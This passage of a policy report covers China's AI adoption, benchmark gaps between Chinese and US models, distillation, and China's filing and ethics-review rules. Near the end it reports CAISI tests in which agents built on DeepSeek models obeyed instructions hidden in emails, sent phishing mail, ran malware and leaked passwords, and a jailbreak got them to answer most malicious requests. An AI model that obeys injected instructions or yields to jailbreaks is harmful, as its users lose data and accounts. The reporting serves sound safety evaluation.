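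Business use of the models has still grown fast. IDC estimates that the enterprise token use it tracks in China grew almost 20-fold in a year, and that more than 60 per cent of leading companies have begun to put generative AI into core work such as research or customer service. These figures need some caution because IDC sells advice on technology spending and was urging companies to set up token budgets. Tokens are also a poor measure of useful work, because an agent that checks its own answers can use many times more tokens than a chatbot for the same task.

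Low token prices don't always keep a company's AI bill small. According to IDC, more than 30 per cent of the leading companies that have begun to use generative AI in core work couldn't control their spending on it. A firm can therefore find AI too expensive while its supplier earns too little from it, especially if most of the firm's money goes on staff and installation.

### Will the use last?

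Consumers have chosen to use AI without any official target for chatbots. The number of times they opened AI assistants and office tools more than doubled in a year, according to Wang, which looks like a lasting habit. Low prices helped, but they are also a risk because somebody has to cover the developers' losses. Graylin writes that DeepSeek has no conventional business model and that its valuation depends partly on expected state support. If prices rose to foreign levels, some of the use would probably disappear.

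Official pressure is more likely to produce use in name only. The campaign to put university patents into products let universities report their own progress, which gave them an opportunity to overstate it. A city that has promised 70 per cent penetration has a similar temptation to exaggerate. Governments can also invest in the companies selling the technology. Chen and Rithmire describe how the city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to bring its robots into local car supply chains. The company's Liuzhou plant reportedly built its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December. A city that owns part of the supplier has a reason to encourage local car plants to buy robots, even if the robots don't save them money.

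Local leaders have other reasons to be cautious about AI that works well. Graylin reports that their superiors judge them on jobs, growth in business and taxes, innovation and social stability. An AI company that opens an office helps with most of these, but a factory that replaces half its inspectors with cameras cuts jobs, even if it becomes more productive. Officials could therefore promote AI that looks impressive and displaces nobody, which is also the AI that firms are most likely to drop when the subsidies end.

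The industry ministry could check this by asking the manufacturers behind its 30 per cent figure whether they had used AI in the past two weeks, as the American survey does, and asking them again a year later. It would also need to ask who paid for the AI. If firms still used it after paying the full cost themselves for a year, that would be good evidence that it was worth having.

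## Does fast conversion bring Chinese models closer to the frontier?

A country can put AI into millions of phones and factories without having the best models, but China's government wants both. Most estimates from 2026 put the top Chinese language models four to eight months behind the best publicly available American ones. Fast conversion of research is probably one reason the gap isn't longer, but it is unlikely to close it, because Chinese developers have far less computing power and American companies still tend to be the first to take new directions.

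### Counting the gap in months

Analysts usually measure the capability gap by taking the best Chinese model's score on a set of standard tests, or benchmarks, and finding when an American model first scored that high. Epoch AI, an American research group, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that led the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

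In May 2026 Epoch AI also compared open-weight models with closed ones, which users can reach only through a company's service. Since January the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average. Most of these models are Chinese, but Google and OpenAI have released some too, and Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed, so this isn't quite a comparison of countries.

Points convert only roughly into months. The average gap between open and closed models was 8 points. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace 8 points take about seven months rather than four. The gap would equal four months only if the leaders had been gaining 24 points a year.

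Scores also rise in jumps, so the measured gap depends on which American model is used for comparison. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150 in August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5 in November 2025). It was five months behind Gemini 3 Pro but more than eight behind GPT-5. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) prefers to draw a smooth line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines, though this can hide a sudden change of pace.

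### Why DeepSeek V4 was two months behind, or eight

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier and roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own published results implied a gap of about two months.

CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations, where statisticians estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of the questions together. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is:

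$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

*θ* is the model's ability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

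The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement. On three public mathematics contests V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent, almost the same as GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78. On abstract puzzles that developers can't normally see, it scored 46 per cent against 79. Companies can train their models on problems that resemble public benchmarks, so I trust the hidden tests more. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw any results, while DeepSeek could choose which results to publish. But CAISI belongs to the department that runs America's chip export controls, so it isn't disinterested either.

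The gap also varies by skill. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model scored 93.1 per cent on one mathematics contest, compared with 91.8 per cent for GPT-5, but 40 per cent on a set of hacking challenges, compared with GPT-5's 73.5 per cent.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, released by Zhipu in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. It did not tune its test setup for GLM-5.2, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

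### What a 2.7 per cent gap means

Stanford University's AI Index found that the top American and Chinese models were 2.7 per cent apart on a leaderboard in March 2026. A small percentage gap does not necessarily mean the models are nearly equal, because the percentage depends on where the scale starts. Epoch AI, for example, sets its scale by giving GPT-5 a score of 150 and an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a score of 130. If it had chosen 50 and 30 instead, every gap in points and months would be the same, but a leader on 160 would score 60, and a model 4.5 points behind it would trail by 7.5 per cent instead of 2.8.

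A test marked out of 100 has a different problem, because the leaders' scores bunch together as they approach full marks. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence found that the US lead over China on LiveBench, a set of puzzles and tasks, fell from 15 per cent early in 2026 to 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) gives the scores behind the last figure as 81.1 for DeepSeek's model and 83.4 for Anthropic's, which means DeepSeek's lost about 14 per cent more marks. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

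### Kimi K3 and the autumn

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model yet. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hadn't expected a Chinese laboratory to come so close for at least another six months. Nvidia, the American chip designer, lost almost $600 billion in market value.

The testing company Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3 at 57 on its index, behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 60. scaling01 estimated the gap on that index at 1.2 to 1.6 months. But short coding problems and agent tests make up 58 per cent of the index, and on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's broader measure, scaling01 found a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

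Commentators also disagreed about how far Chinese models trail U.S. ones. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the belief in a gap of six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that the gap was six months, and at least four, and wrote that the model was exactly on the existing Chinese trend.

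More specialised tests gave mixed results. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked the model second to Claude Fable 5 on a private test of office work, by 1,543 points to 1,574, though Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task. The gap was wider in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps of the network attack on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit software flaws, Kimi K3 never took full control of a target, while the best American models did so 20 times.

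These comparisons use released models, and American companies often hold theirs back from release. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview, a stronger model than Fable 5, from February 2026. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would match it around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, if Chinese developers keep up their present pace.

The gap seemed almost to close in October, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 53 and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 58.

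By late November Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and the new leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. The gap had grown from three points to 18 in five weeks. Kimi's score fell because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests. An earlier change had lowered GLM-5.2's score from 51 in July to 39 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2*. Fable 5.2 was also a real advance, and the gap tends to be widest just after the leader releases a new model.

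Tom's Hardware estimated that the gap between Chinese models and the frontier could grow to nine months. Its main evidence was that GLM-5.3, Zhipu's August model, was six to seven months behind. That figure seems to come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which covers only hacking.

| Estimate | Models | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | Many benchmarks | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
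| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, early 2026 | Many benchmarks | 4 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields, some tests hidden | About 8 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch AI's index, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

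### How fast conversion could help

When an American company releases a model with a new capability, a Chinese developer has to work out how it was done, test the idea and train its own model. Chinese developers have usually put their own methods into products within three to seven months, so they are practised at testing and training. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that even a company that knew a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for the training run. A gap of four to eight months is therefore not far above the minimum for a follower. Faster conversion might shorten the gap by a month or two, but a follower can't get ahead just by copying faster.

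The best argument that China's system speeds up its models is that Chinese companies release their model weights openly. DeepSeek's V4 uses a training method that Moonshot had scaled up, and Zhipu built DeepSeek's sparse attention into GLM-5 within five months. AI companies spend most of their computing on experiments, so a firm that can start from a rival's working model saves a lot of it. But American companies can download the same models and read the same papers, and they publish much less in return, so sharing probably helps Chinese companies catch up with each other more than with OpenAI.

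Companies also have commercial reasons to release weights. A company with few chips can't serve many customers, but if it releases the weights, other firms can run the model and make it better known. In August 2026, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, though closed models took 96 per cent of the revenue there in mid-2025.

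Open models have also become harder to run. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the browser maker Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips for running it, so few of the people who can download it can use it. China's government may also slow the release of open models. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of some AI technologies, and the business news site Inc. Russia reports that this includes open weights.

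Another argument is that wide use in industry produces data for better models. The evidence comes mainly from facial recognition, where firms with access to more police video went on to release more products. Pictures of faulty steel improve a steelworks' inspection system but do little for a language model's reasoning. Records of programmers working with a coding assistant would be more useful, and American companies have the advantage there because Anthropic's sales are far larger than Zhipu's.

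State money also keeps many developers in business. Lea counts more than 1,100 large language models in China and thinks the industry could lose money until 2030. With so many companies, one bad decision matters less. The lead among Chinese developers passed between DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu within months in 2026, and a country that had backed a single champion might have picked the wrong one. But chips are scarce, and every company the state supports uses some of them, often to repeat a rival's experiments. Nobody has measured whether the extra attempts are worth splitting the chips among so many companies, which is the main question about this policy.

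### Ten times less computing

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also roughly estimates that training GPT-5 took about 16 times as much computing as DeepSeek used for V3.2, yet V3.2 came within four points of GPT-5 on the Capabilities Index.

American export controls cause much of the shortage. They keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, so Chinese companies have bought weaker ones, rented computing power in other Asian countries or, in some cases, used smuggled chips. After Kimi K3 came out, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, Inc. Russia reports. In the autumn the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting computing power. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu has since delayed its planned releases because it can't get enough advanced chips.

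Huawei, China's leading chip designer, can't yet match Nvidia's chips. Its forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do between 35 and 50 quadrillion. The Nvidia chip also has twice the memory and moves data in and out of it about five times as fast. To make up the difference, China would need many more chips, and the electricity and software to run them together.

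Lea argues that China's progress raises questions about whether the controls work. But in Epoch AI's figures, neither the ratio of American to Chinese computing nor the capability gap seems to have changed much, as one would expect if computing determined the gap. The controls may therefore have kept China from catching up, even though they haven't stopped its progress. The tighter rental rules should help show which reading is right. Models released in 2027 will be the first trained entirely under those rules, and a wider gap that year would be good evidence that chips matter more than anything Chinese policy has done.

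Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder, has said that the gap between Chinese models and the frontier may be widening. He stands to benefit from more support for Chinese laboratories, but he also knows the problem better than most outsiders.

### Distillation

A company with little computing power can benefit from a rival's by training its own model on the rival's answers, a technique called distillation. Strictly, distillation means training a small model to match the probabilities that a large one gives to each possible next word, which requires access to the large model's inner workings. Chinese companies don't have that access to Claude or GPT. Critics accuse them of a simpler method, in which they send the American model a huge number of questions through its normal paid service, save the answers and train their own model on them.

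This doesn't take much text. DeepSeek's R1 has passed on a good part of its reasoning ability to smaller models with about 4 billion tokens of its answers. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude, according to Epoch AI, or 25 times as much. DeepSeek's own experiments with Alibaba's Qwen models show both how well the method works and where it stops:

| Model | Active parameters | School mathematics contest | Graduate science questions |
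|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The science questions have four possible answers, so the smallest model is doing little better than guessing.

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets companies reach a given level of ability with several times less computing. If the true figure is three, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's computing would perform as if it had 30 per cent, which is still well short. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, because their training answers tend to cover the kinds of problem found in benchmarks. Distillation also can't replace reinforcement learning, so Chinese companies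 still have to pay for that.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and the White House has made the same charge against Moonshot. Several Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Thezvi thinks it clearly contributed to Kimi K3 but falls far short of fully explaining it. That seems right to me, since a laboratory can't build a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from a rival's answers alone. American companies are now making distillation harder by hiding most of their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy, and Anthropic described stronger defences in October.

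Distillation needs a better model to copy, so it can narrow China's gap with the frontier but can't take China into the lead.

### From 1 to 10, not from 0 to 1

A common criticism of Chinese technology companies is that they are good at going from 1 to 10 but not from 0 to 1. On this view, they quickly improve a technology and make it cheaper once someone else has shown that it works, but seldom invent one themselves.

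The history of language models mostly supports this. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, divide that history into three stages: chatbots, then models that reason at length, then agents that can do long pieces of work. An American company opened each stage, and others then worked out what it had done. They found that open models are catching up faster than before. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview. In the agent stage, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

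They conclude that the time open models take to catch up halves with each stage. I am less sure, because there are only three stages and they chose the models and tests for each. They also ran the comparison with GPT-5.2, which an open model passed in six months, down less than a third from eight and a half. The first stage is also weak evidence about China, since the open model that caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo was Meta's. The firm's staff still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests.

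The criticism goes too far in some ways. Companies in other countries have adopted GRPO, DeepSeek's new method for training models to reason, and some of DeepSeek's ways of saving memory. Chinese companies also publish their inventions while OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of theirs secret, so outsiders can't fairly compare how many each side has made. But the best-known Chinese inventions make an existing kind of model cheaper to train or run, as one would expect from clever engineers with too few chips. American companies can afford to test what happens when a model is made ten times larger, and some of the big discoveries have come from doing that.

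Better conversion can't fix this, because conversion begins after someone has had the idea. If the criticism is right, China would gain more from spending more on basic research and computing for risky experiments than from cutting another month from the time between paper and product.

### Does the state set the pace?

So far the evidence suggests that private companies have contributed more than the state to the progress of Chinese models. DeepSeek made its main breakthroughs before any state-backed investor joined, and Alibaba pays for its models out of its own revenue. The strongest evidence for the state's role is Zhipu, in which city and district governments have invested heavily. scaling01 estimates that Zhipu has been gaining 16.2 index points a year, compared with 13.8 for Moonshot and 14.3 for OpenAI. But the estimate is uncertain, and Zhipu would presumably have bought the same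 chips with private money.

A better test would trace who funded the work behind the main techniques in DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5, using the grants acknowledged in the relevant papers. If half of the techniques began in state-funded laboratories, the government would deserve much of the credit, even though private companies built the models. If nearly all of them began inside the companies, the state's contribution would be mostly the universities that trained the staff.

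The government could also learn a lot from the national network of data centres it is planning. It could give computing time to developers by lottery, or by a scored competition in which some applicants only just missed out. If the winners' next models closed the gap with American ones and the losers' didn't, that would show that state computing was determining how fast developers caught up. A lottery or competition would be an unusual way to treat a strategic industry, though, and officials would probably rather give the chips to the companies they expect to succeed. Nobody could then tell whether the chips or the companies' own strengths made the difference.

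## Do safety checks keep up with fast release?

Before a company can offer a chatbot to the public in China, officials test its answers for forbidden content, a process that usually takes two to six months. The law requires no comparable test of whether a model can break into computer networks or help someone make a weapon. A developer that only posts its model online for others to download can probably skip the content test. China's checks therefore keep up with fast release fairly well on political content, but much less well on dangerous capabilities.

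### Ethics review in the laboratory

The first check applies before there is a product. In early April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other government bodies issued trial measures on AI ethics review, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). They cover research and development in China that could pose risks to human dignity, public order, health or the environment, so a university group can need approval even for a model it never releases.

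The project leader applies to the institution's own ethics committee, with a description of the algorithms, data, funding and expected uses, plus a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five members must attend the review meeting. The committee has 30 days to approve the project, reject it or ask for changes, and judges it on benefit to people, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceable responsibility and privacy. It reviews approved projects again, usually at least once a year. Two members are enough to review low-risk work, and an institution without a committee can use an outside review centre.

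Some projects also need a second review by government-appointed experts, which takes up to another 30 days. This applies to systems that merge people and machines in ways that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; models and apps that can sway public opinion; and highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety is at stake. General chatbots can sway public opinion, but Article 26 lets developers skip the expert review if another procedure, such as the generative AI filing, already covers ethics. The filing is therefore the main check from outside the company for most public chatbots.

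Hacking, weapons and models that copy themselves aren't on the expert list. A committee could still raise them under controllability, but the institution that wants the project to go ahead also chooses the committee. The measures have no penalties of their own, as SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) points out, so officials have to punish violations under older laws. The industry ministry started in May with a pilot in provinces that already host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The best sign of how seriously committees take the job would be the number of projects they reject or change, but it is too early to know that number.

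### How the generative AI filing works

The legal basis for the filing is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The article is one sentence long, and regulators have built a much larger procedure from it.

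*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise, describes China's registration process for algorithms and generative AI, based on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. Since 2022, companies have had to register recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in an app, within ten working days of launch. The lawyers regarded this as largely a formality. Generative AI products for the public go through the same registry and then a second, harder process before launch.

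In the second process, the company submits its own test results and gives the provincial internet regulator accounts to try the model. Some lawyers said the regulator pays outside agencies to do the testing. If the testers don't like the answers, the company adjusts the model and the testers try it again, sometimes for several rounds. National officials then review the filing. Mercedes-Benz's in-car assistant, which uses a model from the owner of the video app Douyin, passed the review of several national authorities in 2025, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025).

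Scholars disagree about whether this filing is a registration or a licence. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many firms only have to register their assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, argued that regulators treat the filing as a licence, withholding acceptance until they are satisfied. The account of repeated testing before launch supports Sheehan. If he is right, China already has an office that can stop a model from going public, and it could add tests for dangerous abilities without creating a new office.

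How much filing work a company faces depends on how it uses the model. According to Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (2026), a firm needs the full filing if it develops, fine-tunes or runs a model itself. A firm that connects its app to a model that has already passed the filing only has to register the app with the local office. The rules cover services offered to the public, which can include business customers. In *How Tight AI Regs Hurt Chinese Firms*, L-squared counted 50 products for businesses among the 151 registered under a related rule in mid-2023. Tools built for a company's own staff generally need no filing.

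### What the testers look for

Regulators don't publish their own test questions, but the standard that companies must use to test themselves is public. A national version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. It grew out of a 2024 technical document, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, which lists 31 risks, including calls to overthrow the state, damage to national unity, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy.

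A company has to prepare a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, a main bank of at least 2,000 test questions, a bank of at least 500 questions the model should refuse to answer and another of at least 500 it should answer. The company then draws questions at random. At least 90 per cent of the answers to the main bank must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

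That last limit stops companies from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. The model has to answer some questions about China's political system and history, and do so in an approved way. The pass marks are fairly lenient. If a company draws 1,000 questions from the main bank, its model can give 100 unacceptable answers and still pass.

These tests measure what a model will say. They don't measure dangerous capabilities, which British and American government testers assessed in Kimi K3 with a simulated network attack. A model that gives perfect answers about the Communist Party could still be a capable hacker, and one that fails because of its answers about a single period of history could be too weak to hack anything.

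The 2024 document tells companies to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for people using models to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no test questions or pass mark for these dangers. So in practice the law requires companies to run the content test but leaves testing for dangerous capabilities up to them.

### Two months or six?

China's regulator had accepted 1,245 generative AI services by the end of October 2026, and local offices had registered another 955 apps or functions built on them, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). The totals don't equal the number of models or companies, since one company can file several services.

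| Date | Services with a full filing | Registered apps and functions |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| End of June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The earlier rows come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and Sabio. Officials accepted about 37 services a month in 2025 and 66 a month in September and October 2026, so the process has sped up as demand has grown. Nobody outside the regulator knows how many companies failed or gave up.

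Beijing's internet office says one-on-one guidance for firms has cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing had 216 filed models by then, more than a quarter of the national total. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, estimates three to six months for a full filing and two to three for registering an app. The official average may be measured from when the office accepts a complete application, while a consultant's client counts from when the work begins. The official average probably also leaves out firms that never finished.

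Chinese developers have often taken three to seven months to put their own new training methods into a product, so a filing process that takes two to six months could nearly double the wait. This rarely happens to the leading firms, because they can put a new model into apps that are already approved, though they have to update their filing when its details change. The delay mainly affects newcomers and new kinds of product.

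One newcomer, Apple, received approval to offer its AI features on iPhones in China in July 2026, and Shanghai's regulator registered them for tablets and laptops in November, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026). Apple's partner Alibaba expected the features to reach Chinese users in December, five months after the first approval, so the filing can't explain the whole delay.

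### Does posting a model online count as a service?

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI but haven't offered a service to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size, test it in any way and let its staff use it, all without a filing. The Measures also don't cover services only for foreigners.

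The text doesn't mention open-weight models. Article 22 defines a provider as someone who uses the technology to provide generative AI services. A developer that uploads a model's parameters doesn't generate text or images for the people who download them, so the most natural reading is that the upload needs no filing. Whoever runs the model for the Chinese public becomes the provider. Sabio's advice fits this reading, since it puts the duty to file on the firm that deploys the model.

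A regulator could argue that a model anyone in China can download is effectively a public service, and lawyers told Bit Wise that officials interpret "public-facing" fairly broadly. But Chinese companies have released hundreds of open models, and treating each upload as a service would be a big change. Developers have a commercial reason to file anyway, because the 2024 technical document requires a firm that builds its service on someone else's model to choose one that has passed filing. An unfiled model is therefore less useful to Chinese customers.

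The ethics measures fill part of the gap, at least on paper, because they apply to research and development whatever the developer does with the result. A developer that posts weights but offers no service has no filing, so it can't use one to avoid the expert review.

| What a developer does in China | Generative AI filing | Ethics review |
|---|---|---|
| Trains and tests a model privately | None | In-house if the work poses ethical risks, plus experts for listed projects |
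| Posts the weights online | Probably none, since the text is silent | The same |
| Adds an already filed model to a public app | Registration with the local office | The same, though registration may replace the experts |
| Opens its own chatbot to the public | Full filing with tests | The same, though the filing may replace the experts |

A company could legally release a very capable model worldwide after only a review by its own committee and, for some models, by a panel of experts. Open weights can't be withdrawn, so if someone finds a dangerous ability a month later, the regulator can close a chatbot but can't delete the downloaded copies.

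### Labels and duties after launch

Since 1 September 2025, rules have required companies to label what their public AI services generate with both a visible mark, such as a note that AI generated the picture, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of the year, reports that the main platforms introduced labels, and that more than 30 companies in an alliance backed by Shanghai's regulator agreed to recognise each other's hidden marks. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* (2026) describes a mandatory technical standard that took effect the same day as the rules.

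Labels help people who come across a fake video on a large Chinese platform, but they offer much less protection against someone who runs an open-weight model at home, because that person can leave the labels out.

Providers also have continuing duties under the Interim Measures. If a service produces illegal content, the provider must stop the output, retrain the model to prevent a repeat and tell the authorities. It must also handle user complaints and explain its training data to inspectors who ask. Officials can order a provider that doesn't comply to suspend its service.

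A guide from September 2025 sorts emergencies into four levels of severity. Under the guide, companies should report the more serious kinds, including grave breaches of "core socialist values" and large data leaks, at once if five occur within 24 hours, if more than 10,000 users are affected or if the effect on the public could be bad. These triggers are easy to apply to offensive answers or stolen data, but they would be a poor fit for a model that helped one person plan an attack, because only one user would be affected until the attack happened.

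Regulators add new rules as new products appear. In 2025 Shanghai officials summoned the makers of a companion chatbot app whose characters had produced vulgar content. National rules for chatbots that imitate people took effect in July 2026. The first such service completed its filing in September or October.

Enforcement figures make it hard to believe that most AI products in China passed a check before launch. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign, officials dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Only about 1,600 services and apps had completed a filing or registration by the end of June 2026. Some of the 14,000 may have been tiny or may have broken other rules, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

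### Voluntary frameworks and company promises

Chinese institutions have written a good deal about dangers that the filing does not cover. The national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework lists loss of human control and help with weapons among the risks of AI, and recommends ways to reduce them. Companies face no penalty for ignoring this guidance.

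The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, went further in July 2025 with a framework for the most advanced models. Under it, developers should add safeguards to a model that crosses a "yellow line", which acts as an early warning, and limit its release. They should suspend work on a model that crosses a "red line". The laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models on dangers such as hacking, persuasion, deception and self-replication. None crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the testers couldn't rule out the same for biological and chemical weapons. These results are now dated because models have improved greatly since then.

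In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a set of safety commitments through an industry alliance and agreed to try to break their own models before release. Zhipu was also the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the international commitments announced at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, which included a promise to publish a plan for handling severe risks.

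Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish such plans and usually release long safety reports with their major models. Californian law now requires the largest developers to publish plans. Chinese companies tend to disclose more about how they train their models but less about the harm the models could do. Some may test for dangerous abilities without publishing the results. Colville reported in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* (October 2026) that ByteDance was expanding its safety testing. But outsiders can't check private tests, and a promise to test is weak evidence that a company would delay a release if the test went badly.

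### How weak are DeepSeek's safeguards?

CAISI, a US Commerce Department testing centre within NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results. One set of tests covered agent hijacking, in which an AI agent obeys instructions hidden in something it reads, such as an email, instead of its user's. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

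The testers also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. With it, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party claims four times as often as the American ones.

The announcement was hardly neutral, since it quotes the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates". But a slightly unfair choice of questions could not explain a gap between 94 and 8 per cent. The bigger limitation is that the tests covered only R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. DeepSeek has since released several stronger models, which may resist attacks better or worse.

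DeepSeek's own assessment partly supports this. In the R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, the company rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reported much better results with the filter it uses in its own service, but people who download the weights don't get a filter unless they add one. A company could therefore pass the Chinese filing with a well-filtered app even if the underlying model was easy to misuse.

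These weaknesses matter more as companies turn chatbots into agents. The content tests in the filing were designed for chatbots, which print something silly or offensive when they obey a hidden instruction. An agent with access to a company's accounts could do real damage if it obeyed one, and the Chinese government is encouraging firms to use agents widely.

### The October 2026 export controls

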